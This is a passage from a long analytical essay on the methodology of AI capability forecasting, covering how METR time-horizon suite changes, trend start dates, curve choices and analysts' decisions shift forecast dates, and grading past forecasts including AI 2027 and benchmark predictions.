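If b is 1, the new suite multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor, so the trend moves up or down but its doubling time stays the same. If b is greater than 1, the new suite spreads the models further apart, so the doubling time looks shorter.

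Costa found a slope of 1.206 across seven models (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so each doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A doubling time of seven months on the old suite would become 5.8 months (7 / 1.206) on the new one, with no change in the models. The 95% interval for the slope gives a range of 5.0 to 6.9 months.

The same calculation casts some doubt on the AI Futures Project's April revision. Dividing its earlier doubling time of 5.5 months by 1.206 gives 4.6 months, close to Lifland's new estimate of 4.5. The change of suite could therefore explain nearly all of the revision, though at the lower end of Costa's interval it would explain hardly any. The group did list the new suite's faster trend among its reasons, along with the results of newer models.

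The faster trend may still be right. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR had added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, so the new suite may well be more accurate. If so, forecasters learned in January that progress had been faster all along, not that it had sped up. Someone who compared the old seven-month figure with a newer one would easily mistake the correction for an acceleration.

Seven models are too few to measure the distortion well. When Costa left out one model at a time, the slope ranged from 1.13 to 1.28. A sample this small has an 80% chance of detecting a distortion only if the slope differs from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a difference of 10% would take about 31 shared models for METR's suites and 23 for a similar link between MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

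Halving the uncertainty takes roughly four times as many models, because chance errors shrink only with the square root of the number of models. The extra precision is worth having because, if a forecast milestone is 11 doublings away at four months each, a 10% error in the slope moves the date by more than four months.

The figures of 23 and 31 assume that the additional models are spread over the old scale in the same way as the first few. Testers could use fewer models if they chose very weak and very strong ones instead of many similar ones, because random error changes the slope of a fitted line less when the points are widely spaced.

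The choice of scale also affects the result. For the six models with scores on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, Costa got a slope of 0.98 using log-odds, 1.31 using raw percentages and 1.98 using logarithms. The harder test therefore seems to preserve the spacing between models in log-odds but nearly double it in logarithms. Log-odds make more sense for scores with a ceiling. But even a slope near 1 doesn't prove that the two tests measure the same ability, because MMLU-Pro has different questions and demands more reasoning.

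### Telling a justified change from a rescue

The best sign that a change is justified is that the forecaster gave the reason for it before the forecast started to fail, because afterwards a forecaster can nearly always find something wrong with the metric. Moore's 1975 revision and Redwood Research's condition both pass this test. The AI Futures Project's move to uplift and revenue largely passes too, because the group had already said in its December discussion that the time horizon's threshold was hugely uncertain. Kokotajlo's lower threshold in April is a weaker case because the reason was a model that had just come out.

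Forecasters also need to measure both the old and new metrics for a period. Kinniment and colleagues do this by including METR's capability index in the same update as its time horizons. Epoch AI similarly tested four metrics together for acceleration and reported the one that showed none.

Finally, forecasters should publish results from both metrics, even when they trust only the new one. In November, the AI Futures Project listed the mid-2028 date from labor uplift next to the earlier ones, so readers can see how much the forecast depends on the choice of metric. In April, it published Kokotajlo's old and new medians, but not the date that the new data would give with the old threshold. By the simple calculation above, that date would have been around the end of 2028, about six months later than his new median.

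Skeptics can do the same by continuing to report the test scores they no longer trust and by saying what success rate on freelance projects would change their minds.

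## How much the answer depends on the analyst's choices

After choosing a metric, a forecaster still has to decide which models to include, which curve to fit and how to turn test results into a score. These choices are harder for readers to spot than a change of metric, which they can usually notice. A forecaster can make them all honestly and still get a date years earlier or later than other reasonable choices would give.

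### How one honest analysis can mislead

The usual worry about flexible analysis is "fishing", or running many tests and reporting the best one. Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that researchers who run only one test can have much the same problem.

Gelman and Loken imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics test when the questions concern health care or the military. The effect might appear only among men, which the researcher could explain by saying that men are more ideological, or only among women, who could be more sensitive to context. The researcher tests one comparison that looks sensible given the data, but with different data would have tested another that seemed just as sensible. If ten independent comparisons would each have fitted the theory, the chance that at least one looks significant by luck is 40%, not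 the usual 5%. Gelman and Loken came to regret using the word "fishing", because researchers who know they ran only one analysis conclude that the problem doesn't affect them.

Researchers also make choices that can change the result before the analysis begins, when they clean and code their data (*Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, 2018).

Forecasters rarely report significance tests, but the same thing can happen to a growth rate. Suppose last year's models improved unusually fast. A forecaster might fit the trend to recent models only, because training methods have changed. If the models had improved at the usual speed, the same forecaster might have used the whole record because it is longer. Either choice is defensible, but a forecaster whose choice depends on the results will mistake some lucky years for accelerations. The published error bars won't account for this,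 because they cover only the analysis that the forecaster ran.

Gelman and Loken add that the problem is small when real differences and samples are large and measurement errors are small. METR's time horizon has grown so much since 2019 that any reasonable analysis would find the growth. Claims that growth sped up in the past year rest on only a few models, so they depend much more on how the analyst handles the data.

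In a multiverse analysis, the analyst runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. Three start dates, three curves and four ways of processing the data would give 36 forecasts. If nearly all of them agree, it doesn't matter which one the analyst preferred, and if they disagree, readers can see which choice causes the differences. The method can't include options that nobody thought of, though, and the share of results that favor a conclusion is not its probability, because some options are more plausible than others.

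### Where the trend starts

The next table shows doubling times from different stretches of METR's data. The figures since 2023 come from *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, and the last two rows come from *METR Time Horizons*. Each date is when the horizon would reach a work month of 167 hours if the trend continued from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes in November 2025.

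| Data behind the trend | Doubling time | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, old tasks | 7 months | October 2028 |
| Since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | February 2028 |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 and 2025, new tasks | 4 months | July 2027 |
| 2025 only, new tasks | 3 months | February 2027 |

All five forecasts start from the same model, so the 20-month spread comes entirely from the slope. Changing the tasks while keeping the start date accounts for more than five months of it. Costa's comparison of the two suites would predict about the same change, since dividing 165 days by Costa's slope of 1.206 gives 137 days.

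A trend fitted to a shorter period is more up to date but much noisier. Suppose each model's measured horizon is typically off the trend by a factor of 1.4, or half a doubling. With 15 models spread evenly over six years, if the measured doubling time is seven months, the true value could be between about 6.5 and 7.6 months. With six models spread over one year, if the measured doubling time is four months, the true value could be between about 3 and almost 7 months. One year of faster growth is therefore barely enough to show that the earlier seven-month rate no longer holds.

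Greenblatt faced this choice in August 2025, when the doubling time was about 210 days over the long run but only 135 days for that year. The speed-up could have been a one-time jump when OpenAI released its o3 model, with progress since then closer to the historical rate. Greenblatt settled on 170 days, a sensible compromise that required judgment because no curve-fitting procedure would have produced it. At that rate, an 80% horizon of one month was about four years away, compared with 3.2 years at 135 days and five years at 210 days.

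Cotra made a similar compromise in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster. METR published the 131-day figure two weeks later. Extending that trend would have given about 40 hours, which was her 80th percentile.

### Which curve to fit

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fits an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, falls on June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR had also tried an S-curve and got an inflection point far in the future. The paper reports a mean squared error of 27 for its S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, which means the S-curve typically misses by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about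 18.

That comparison depends on how the analyst measures error. The paper fitted its S-curve to minimize squared errors in minutes, whereas METR minimizes errors in the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, overestimating a 4-minute horizon by a factor of two gives a squared error of 16, while missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% gives 256. The newest models therefore largely determine the S-curve, and data from before 2024 hardly affects it. With logarithms, an error of a factor of two counts the same at any horizon. The paper says that comparing the two errors isn't fair.

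METR distrusts S-curves because small differences in early data can change them drastically. The result also illustrates this problem, since adding a few models and using a different measure of error moved the inflection point from the distant future to the recent past.

Later models' results are strong evidence against the S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. According to tdo (2025), in *tdo's Shortform*, the best horizons around June 2025 were 92 minutes for o3 and 110 minutes for Grok 4, so the fitted curve could never rise much above three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which isn't in the paper's data, had already reached 4 hours and 49 minutes on the old tasks.

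The paper also has a more elaborate model, which multiplies two S-curves, one for ordinary training and one for reasoning. It matched METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. METR's November estimate of about a work week for the newest models shows no levelling. The paper allows for another breakthrough to restart growth, which makes this model hard to refute.

Curves that bend upwards are also hard to rule out. Moss (2026) fitted four curve shapes to METR's newer data in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* and found that they described the past about equally well. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches two thresholds at 50% success. Moss links the 125-year threshold to the AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated coding.

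| Shape of the trend | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (superexponential) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The curves other than the saturating one give dates that differ by ten months at the lower threshold and by more than two and a half years at the higher one. The choice of curve therefore matters much more to someone who thinks that automating AI research requires very long horizons.

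The definition of a month may be another such choice. Moss's doubling time for the exponential is 4.3 months, the same as the 131 days in the earlier table, but the one-month date is a year later. If Moss counted a month as 720 clock hours instead of 167 working hours, that would explain nine months of the difference.

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The data barely changed the estimate of that date from the one implied by Moss's prior assumptions. Forecasters who expect such a curve are therefore relying on arguments about how AI will develop rather than on the measurements.

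### The dispute over *AI 2027*

The superexponential curve became a central issue in the debate over the timelines model behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In June 2025, titotal criticized the model at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. *The practical value of flawed models* says much of that critique was aimed at the curve's unjustified shape. That essay's author had set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code. The AI Futures Project updated its model shortly before the critique appeared, and titotal said the update addressed some of the objections but not most.

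A curve like this is hard to check against the past. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before and the latest took seven months, the previous ten took almost 11 years in total. On METR's original trend, ten doublings took about six years. If the latest doubling instead took four months, the previous ten took just over six years, close to METR's figure. Whether the curve fits history therefore depends on the current doubling time, which depends on where the forecaster starts the trend.

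The model's authors replied that their model was imperfect but the "least bad" one available. They thought it was worth publishing because people could see where their estimates came from, criticize them and build something better. titotal wanted a model to have a strong conceptual justification, or to match existing data, before anyone based decisions on it. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the disagreement to how closely a model must match past data, and suggests that titotal sometimes demanded too much.

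Moss's results suggest that METR's data give little reason to prefer a superexponential curve, but also little reason to rule one out. Well-informed forecasters can therefore start from very different assumptions. In August 2025, Greenblatt gave a 10–15% chance that superexponential growth would make doublings average twice as fast as the 170-day trend before AIs reached a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability. Kokotajlo gave it about 35%.

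### How test results become a horizon

Other choices affect the points on the chart as well as the line through them. Until March 3, 2026, METR fitted each AI's success curve with regularization, a penalty that discourages steep curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) calls this a mistake. The penalty made every curve a little too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones.

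Fixing the mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the correction, so the uncorrected figure was at most about 15 hours. The correction hardly matters for a forecast, because a 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, or about five weeks of progress at the recent pace.

METR tried many analyses that were as reasonable as its own, which is close to a multiverse analysis for one model. The result for Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to the choice of analysis because it was nearest the upper limit of the tasks.

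| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Cap all tasks at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Use the same slope for every AI | about 8.4 hours |
| Adjust for errors in human times | 7.6 hours |
| Use only private tasks | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks and adjusted times | 5.3 hours |

METR also tried counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although this could only raise Opus 4.6's success rate, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Under the standard curve, a strong model should almost always succeed on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and there were too few long tasks to correct this. Counting those failures as successes made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon and nearly doubled the 80% horizon.

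METR explained in January that its curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a change at one end affects the other. An AI's 50% and 80% horizons are therefore not separate measurements, and agreement between their trends is weaker evidence than it seems.

The result for private tasks shows how much a few tasks can matter. Most of the drop came from RE-Bench, a small set of public machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.6 did far better on these than Opus 4.5, and succeeded every time on one task that Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just especially good at this type of problem.

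The adjustment for human times addresses the more general problem of noise in the task lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are therefore likely to be ones whose times were too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the correction, METR added extra noise to the data, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The result is very uncertain, and METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

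For some of these choices, the evidence favors one option. When METR tested the curves on tasks it had left out of the fitting, the curves that gave every AI the same slope predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian reproduced this result. On that evidence, 8.4 hours is a better estimate for Opus 4.6 than 12 hours.

Estimates of 80% horizons vary even more. For the last model in Moss's data, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, Moss estimated about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only about 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task of a given length, because some tasks are far harder than their length suggests. METR's estimate was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR used the same definition as Moss's lower estimate but got horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models.

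The statistician suspected that the gap came from tasks whose human times were only expert guesses. Moss, unlike the statistician, used those guesses when estimating how much difficulty varies between tasks of the same length. Only about five of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them.

### A steady growth rate and an uncertain date

In its original 2025 paper, METR ran a sensitivity analysis and found similar trends on various subsets of its tasks. It concluded that even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, forecast dates would move by only about two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months per doubling.

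METR was less sure of the growth rate and thought the horizon was doubling between one and four times a year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about 50 minutes, which would have to double 7.6 times to reach a work month. That would take just under two years at four doublings a year and more than seven and a half years at one.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis in November 2026 similarly found that the doubling time was steady, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If an error affects every task equally, it moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

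The 2.3 is the typical difference between the people who did the tasks. METR's separate estimate comes to about 2.2, so the figure seems reliable. The horizons are less likely to be off by that much, because nearly all the times would have to be wrong in the same direction.

These checks mostly vary how the calculation uses human task times, so they provide little evidence about the effect of choosing a different start date, curve or definition. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than METR's human testers. The horizon defined this way doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

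The reason is mostly geometric. If METR's formula for an AI's success, with its ability α and slope β, also describes people, the two lines cross where:

log2(horizon) = (α_AI − α_human) / (β_AI − β_human)

Suppose the horizon is the task length at which an AI's success rate drops to that of people. If the AI does better than people on short tasks but its success rate falls slightly faster with length, a small improvement lengthens the horizon greatly. If its success rate falls no faster than theirs, the horizon is infinite. The growth rate is therefore sensitive to how the analyst defines a horizon, although it is robust to errors in how long people took.

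Even with the definition and the curve fixed, the remaining choices can move the forecast date by years. The table below shows a very small multiverse analysis that starts from Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It combines two of METR's estimates of Opus 4.6's horizon with two thresholds and three doubling times.

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Threshold | Doubling every 3 months | Every 131 days | Every 7 months |
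|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 167 hours | January 2027 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 7.2 hours | 167 hours | March 2027 | September 2027 | September 2028 |
| 12 hours | 2,000 hours | December 2027 | September 2028 | May 2030 |
| 7.2 hours | 2,000 hours | February 2028 | January 2029 | October 2030 |

Changing the estimate of the model's horizon moves the date by two to five months. Changing the threshold moves it by 11 to 25 months, and switching from the fastest trend to the slowest moves it by 15 to 32 months. The horizon estimates, which statisticians have studied most closely, therefore affect the date least. The seven-month trend is hard to defend after two years of faster growth, but even without it the dates span two years.

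### Whether agreeing methods confirm one another

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project got similar dates for Automated Coder by extrapolating the time horizon, coding uplift and revenue. This agreement would be good evidence for those dates if the three methods were independent, but it is weaker evidence the more likely they are to be wrong together.

If three forecasts are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, they are worth this many independent forecasts:

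effective number = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Three forecasts count as three independent forecasts if they are uncorrelated, as 1.5 if their correlation is 0.5, and as 1.15 if it is 0.8.

Nobody has measured the correlation in this case, but it is probably high, because the methods use the same model and the same people chose its inputs. Those people also knew the other methods' answers. If the revenue method had given 2040, they would probably have looked for a problem, and they could have defended many changes, such as to which companies they included or how quickly they assumed growth would slow. When a method gives the expected answer, nobody has much reason to look for a problem. Gelman and Loken describe this situation, which can arise without dishonesty.

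The agreement still rules out some errors, because test results, staff surveys and company accounts come from different sources. If METR's tasks were badly unrepresentative of real work, for example, that would not distort the revenue figures. But the choice of forecaster made a large difference. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were more than two years apart, although both forecasters used the same model and much the same evidence.

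Other apparent confirmations have similar problems. A METR researcher published a timelines model in early 2026, but METR describes it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's. Similar dates from the two models would mainly show that the simplification had little effect on the forecast.

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR looked for the same trend in other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use. METR considered each benchmark noisy but found that together they pointed to a similar trend. A critic of METR's chart, writing at Transformer, objected that these benchmarks share many of the chart's faults. Annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models to do well on all of them. Averaging many benchmarks reduces noise that differs between them but doesn't remove a bias they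 share.

Most outside checks on METR's work, including those by ErnestScribbler, Moss, and Nguyen and Fithian, reanalyze METR's own data. They can reveal errors in its statistics, but not how different tasks would have changed the results.

### What would reduce the problem

Preregistration means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the results. For a forecast, the plan would name the metric, the stretch of data, the curve and the threshold. New data can't influence these choices, but they can still be bad. Someone who preregistered a forecast in 2018 that training compute would keep doubling every 3.4 months would still have been wrong.

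Preregistration also works poorly when the test keeps changing. Within four months of Cotra's January predictions, METR had replaced its tasks, corrected its calculations and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A useful plan would therefore cover such changes, for example by committing the forecaster to convert new scores to the old scale and report both.

Fixing the threshold in advance would have prevented Kokotajlo from lowering the required horizon after seeing Opus 4.6. But the lower threshold may have been an improvement, since nobody knows the right one. Forecasters could give dates for the same few thresholds in every update, which would leave them free to change their minds and let readers see the effect.

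Published code and data have probably helped most so far. Because the *AI 2027* team and METR had released their work, titotal could examine how the *AI 2027* model worked, and METR's critics could refit its curves. Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will look closely, and some important data are still missing. Moss, for example, had only the average human time for each task. METR has good reason to keep most tasks private, because companies could train models on them.

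For its report on Anthropic's acceleration, METR could publish only a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders can't run a multiverse analysis on redacted data, but METR could run one and publish the range of results if Anthropic agreed.

Reanalysis also takes less labor than it used to. AI wrote practically all the code for ErnestScribbler's study. Forecasters can now easily run hundreds of combinations of choices, so they have less excuse for showing only one. They can just as easily run hundreds and publish only their favorite, which is a reason to release the full set of results.

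Several independent teams would address the part of the problem that code can't. Each team would get the same question and data and choose its own analysis without seeing the others' answers, so the spread of dates would show how much the analysts' choices matter. Teams that also built their own tasks and timed their own people could find biases in METR's tasks and timings, but this would cost much more. The AI Futures Project could try a smaller version by having a different person set the inputs for each metric and comparing the dates only after everyone has finished.

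## How forecasts made from each metric have turned out

A forecast that gives a date can fail because its starting value was out of date, the growth rate changed, the threshold was set too high or too low, or the metric stopped tracking progress.

Forecasts based on compute have the longest record, and they got growth rates wrong. Raw compute grew much more slowly than OpenAI's 2018 trend implied, and algorithms improved much faster than Cotra assumed in 2020. Most forecasts based on the other metrics covered only one to four years, so many can already be checked.

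### Benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, which pays people for accurate probabilities. Steinhardt reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). For June 2022, the forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best score was about 68%. They had considered both results very unlikely. Progress on a video-recognition test was also somewhat faster than forecast, but models' resistance to deliberately altered images improved more slowly than forecast.

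The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened. Forecasters expected it to gain 0.7 units in log-odds by June 2022, but it gained 2.6. Over the following year it gained another 0.8, reaching 69.6%, so the growth rate they forecast would have been about right for the second year. The first-year miss came from a single model, Minerva, whose result appeared on the day the forecasts came due. The forecasts would have looked far better if the deadline had been one day earlier.

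Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the second year, combining trends with a list of specific improvements that researchers were likely to make. The outcomes fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, according to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters again badly underestimated MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

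Participants in a 2022 tournament on existential risk made a similar mistake. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that models later achieved.

| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters, who are generalists with strong track records, were about as accurate as the experts across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their weakness was specific to AI. They did worse on AI partly because they started from an out-of-date value. In the first round, their 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%, less than five points above what Minerva had just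 scored.

### A formula against a crowd

The tournament compared two kinds of human judgment. For 2025, a formula and a crowd forecast the same benchmarks.

The formula comes from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), which tested six ways of predicting a benchmark score. Each starts from either a model's release date or its training compute. Some predict the score directly with an S-curve, while others first predict a general measure of capability with a straight line. The two general measures were Elo, a rating based on people's votes between two models' answers, and PC-1, a statistical summary of many benchmarks that works much like a capability index.

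To backtest the methods, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the best models' scores in the next group. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from release date | Starting from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
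| Through PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

This supports forecasting a combined measure and then converting it into a score, at least when starting from the release date. It provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead, because some of the test periods lasted only two months and contained few leading models.

For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo, which were public for nearly all leading models. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the crowd's forecasts, which come from an AI Digest survey of 421 people, mostly early-career AI professionals who expected rapid progress. The formula's forecasts were for January 2026, and the crowd's were for the end of 2025.

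| Benchmark | Formula | Crowd's median | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 matches human experts) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the first two benchmarks, the formula and the crowd came within four points of each other and missed in the same direction. The formula did much worse on RE-Bench, where its only data came from agents that nobody had tried hard to optimize. It predicted a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because nearly all their data predated reasoning models.

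The forecast for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high because the metric was flawed. The formula assumed that a perfect model would score 100%. Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of the questions were faulty, so it doubted that these had kept scores near 80%. But OpenAI later found that many of the tasks models kept failing had checks that rejected correct solutions, which makes a lower maximum score more plausible.

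The crowd was also close on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual), but too low on computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual). Its biggest error was on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which was $30.4 billion rather than the $16 billion it forecast.

Almost half of that error came from the starting value. The survey gave a baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on an August figure for OpenAI, while the true total at the end of 2024 was around $6.4 billion. The crowd's forecast amounted to 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct baseline. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

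Cotra, who came third in the survey, also underestimated revenue, but in the same year overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark.

### Time horizons

Before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Greenblatt thought the best AI might have an eight-hour time horizon by then. This view was based on the causes of progress rather than on a trend. Companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning, and they might also get much larger training runs to work. Both happened to some extent, but neither produced a large jump, and GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short of eight hours.

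Greenblatt responded by cutting the probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by forecasting a horizon of two work weeks around the start of 2028, based on a 170-day doubling time. This was probably an overcorrection. Extrapolating that trend from GPT-5 gives a horizon of 40 hours, or one work week, in July 2027, but METR put the newest models at about that level in November 2026. METR's change of tasks may account for some of the difference. In 2026 Greenblatt raised the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 to just under 30%, as Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains.

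On January 14, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026. In early March, she wrote that it was no longer very plausible that AIs would still fail half of 24-hour tasks by December. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours with more than ten months left in the year. Her new guess was over 100 hours, though she doubted that METR could measure it. METR's November estimate lies between the two guesses, close to her original 80th percentile of 40 hours.

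Another of Cotra's January forecasts implied a more accurate time horizon. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she predicted that the top score on Epoch's capability index would rise from 154 to 169 during 2026. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, that 15-point gain means three doublings. The best model in January had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, which three doublings would raise to about 39 hours, almost exactly METR's November figure. The index forecast is also close, since the top score was about 167 in late October. Cotra had moved her time horizon forecast only part of the way from the long-run trend to the recent one, whereas her index forecast nearly matched the recent trend.

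*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that someone extending the capability index's trend in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the progress that followed. But the researchers made that forecast after seeing the outcome, so it is weaker evidence than Cotra's forecast.

A panel of experts and superforecasters predicted METR's 80% horizon less accurately than a simple trend did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on April 20, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

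Starting from 1.5 hours, METR's original rate of doubling every seven months gives 3.4 hours by the end of December. The experts' median matches that projection, although METR had revised the rate months earlier. The faster rate METR published in January, doubling every 131 days, gives 5.8 hours. Forecasters in April had already seen this faster rate, though it is easy to choose in hindsight.

Todd (2026) describes the same habit in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In early 2025, Todd often forecast halfway between the older trend and the faster one since 2024, because Todd couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last.

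Todd also gives an example in which forecasters overestimated how difficult a task would be for AI, in effect setting the threshold too high. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had expected a gap between problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need new insights, and partly for that reason had given only a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

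### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is the most useful single case because its team filled the scenario with dated numbers and then graded them. The scenario was faster than most of them expected. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 before publication, though 2027 was still his single most likely year, and other team members had later medians. The post suggests treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome.

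The grades measure pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as the scenario predicted. For example, a company in the scenario reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two and a half months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation by October, after about six months, so the pace was roughly 0.4.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the accuracy of their forecasts varied widely by metric. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, with OpenAI at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. Compute was mostly on schedule, except that probably no company had trained a model with much more compute than GPT-4.5. The SWE-bench Verified score was far behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of 85%. The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained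 an error.

They averaged the results within categories first, which gave an overall grade of 65%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), written by an outside reader, reached a similar result earlier. It judged that every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September. Five months of predicted progress therefore took six months, which is 83% of the predicted pace.

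By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues had raised their grade to 70–90%. Some of the increase came from new data, but they had also removed old predictions, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025, when SWE-bench Verified scores had fallen well short of the prediction. The grade also affects their forecasts. At 75% of the scenario's pace, Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

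Revenue moved further ahead of the scenario, which has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic at around $65 billion. Naam calculates that the scenario's 80% time horizon is 111 times what OpenAI measured on its own delegated work and 114 times what Google measured. A prediction that is on schedule for METR's tasks can therefore be far too high for real work, although impossible tasks may exaggerate the gap.

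### How a forecast can be both behind and ahead

Uplift in AI research got the worst grade in February. A critic at Second Thoughts pointed out that the uplift was only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% figure mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centers.

One of the scenario's authors replied that the grade was arguably too harsh. The AI Futures Project explained that they had published before METR's experiment found that AI slowed developers down, so their estimate for early 2025 was too high. For example, if they had assumed a 10% speed-up at the start of 2025 and predicted 20% a year later, but then decided that the true figures were 2% and 10%, the speed-up would have grown by eight points, close to the predicted ten. The measured pace of progress would still be zero, because the speed-up would only have reached the scenario's starting level.

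Nine months later, the result reversed. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x. The scenario doesn't reach that speedup until about April 2027, so reality was five months ahead of the scenario on this measure.

AI can be behind the scenario on capability but ahead of it on research acceleration, because the scenario separately predicts how capable AI will be on each date and how much an AI of a given capability speeds up research. In November 2026, 19 months after publication, real AIs progressing at 80% of the scenario's pace would have been about as capable as the scenario's AIs of July 2026. If they were speeding up research by 1.7x, they had as much effect as the scenario predicted for AIs nine months more advanced.

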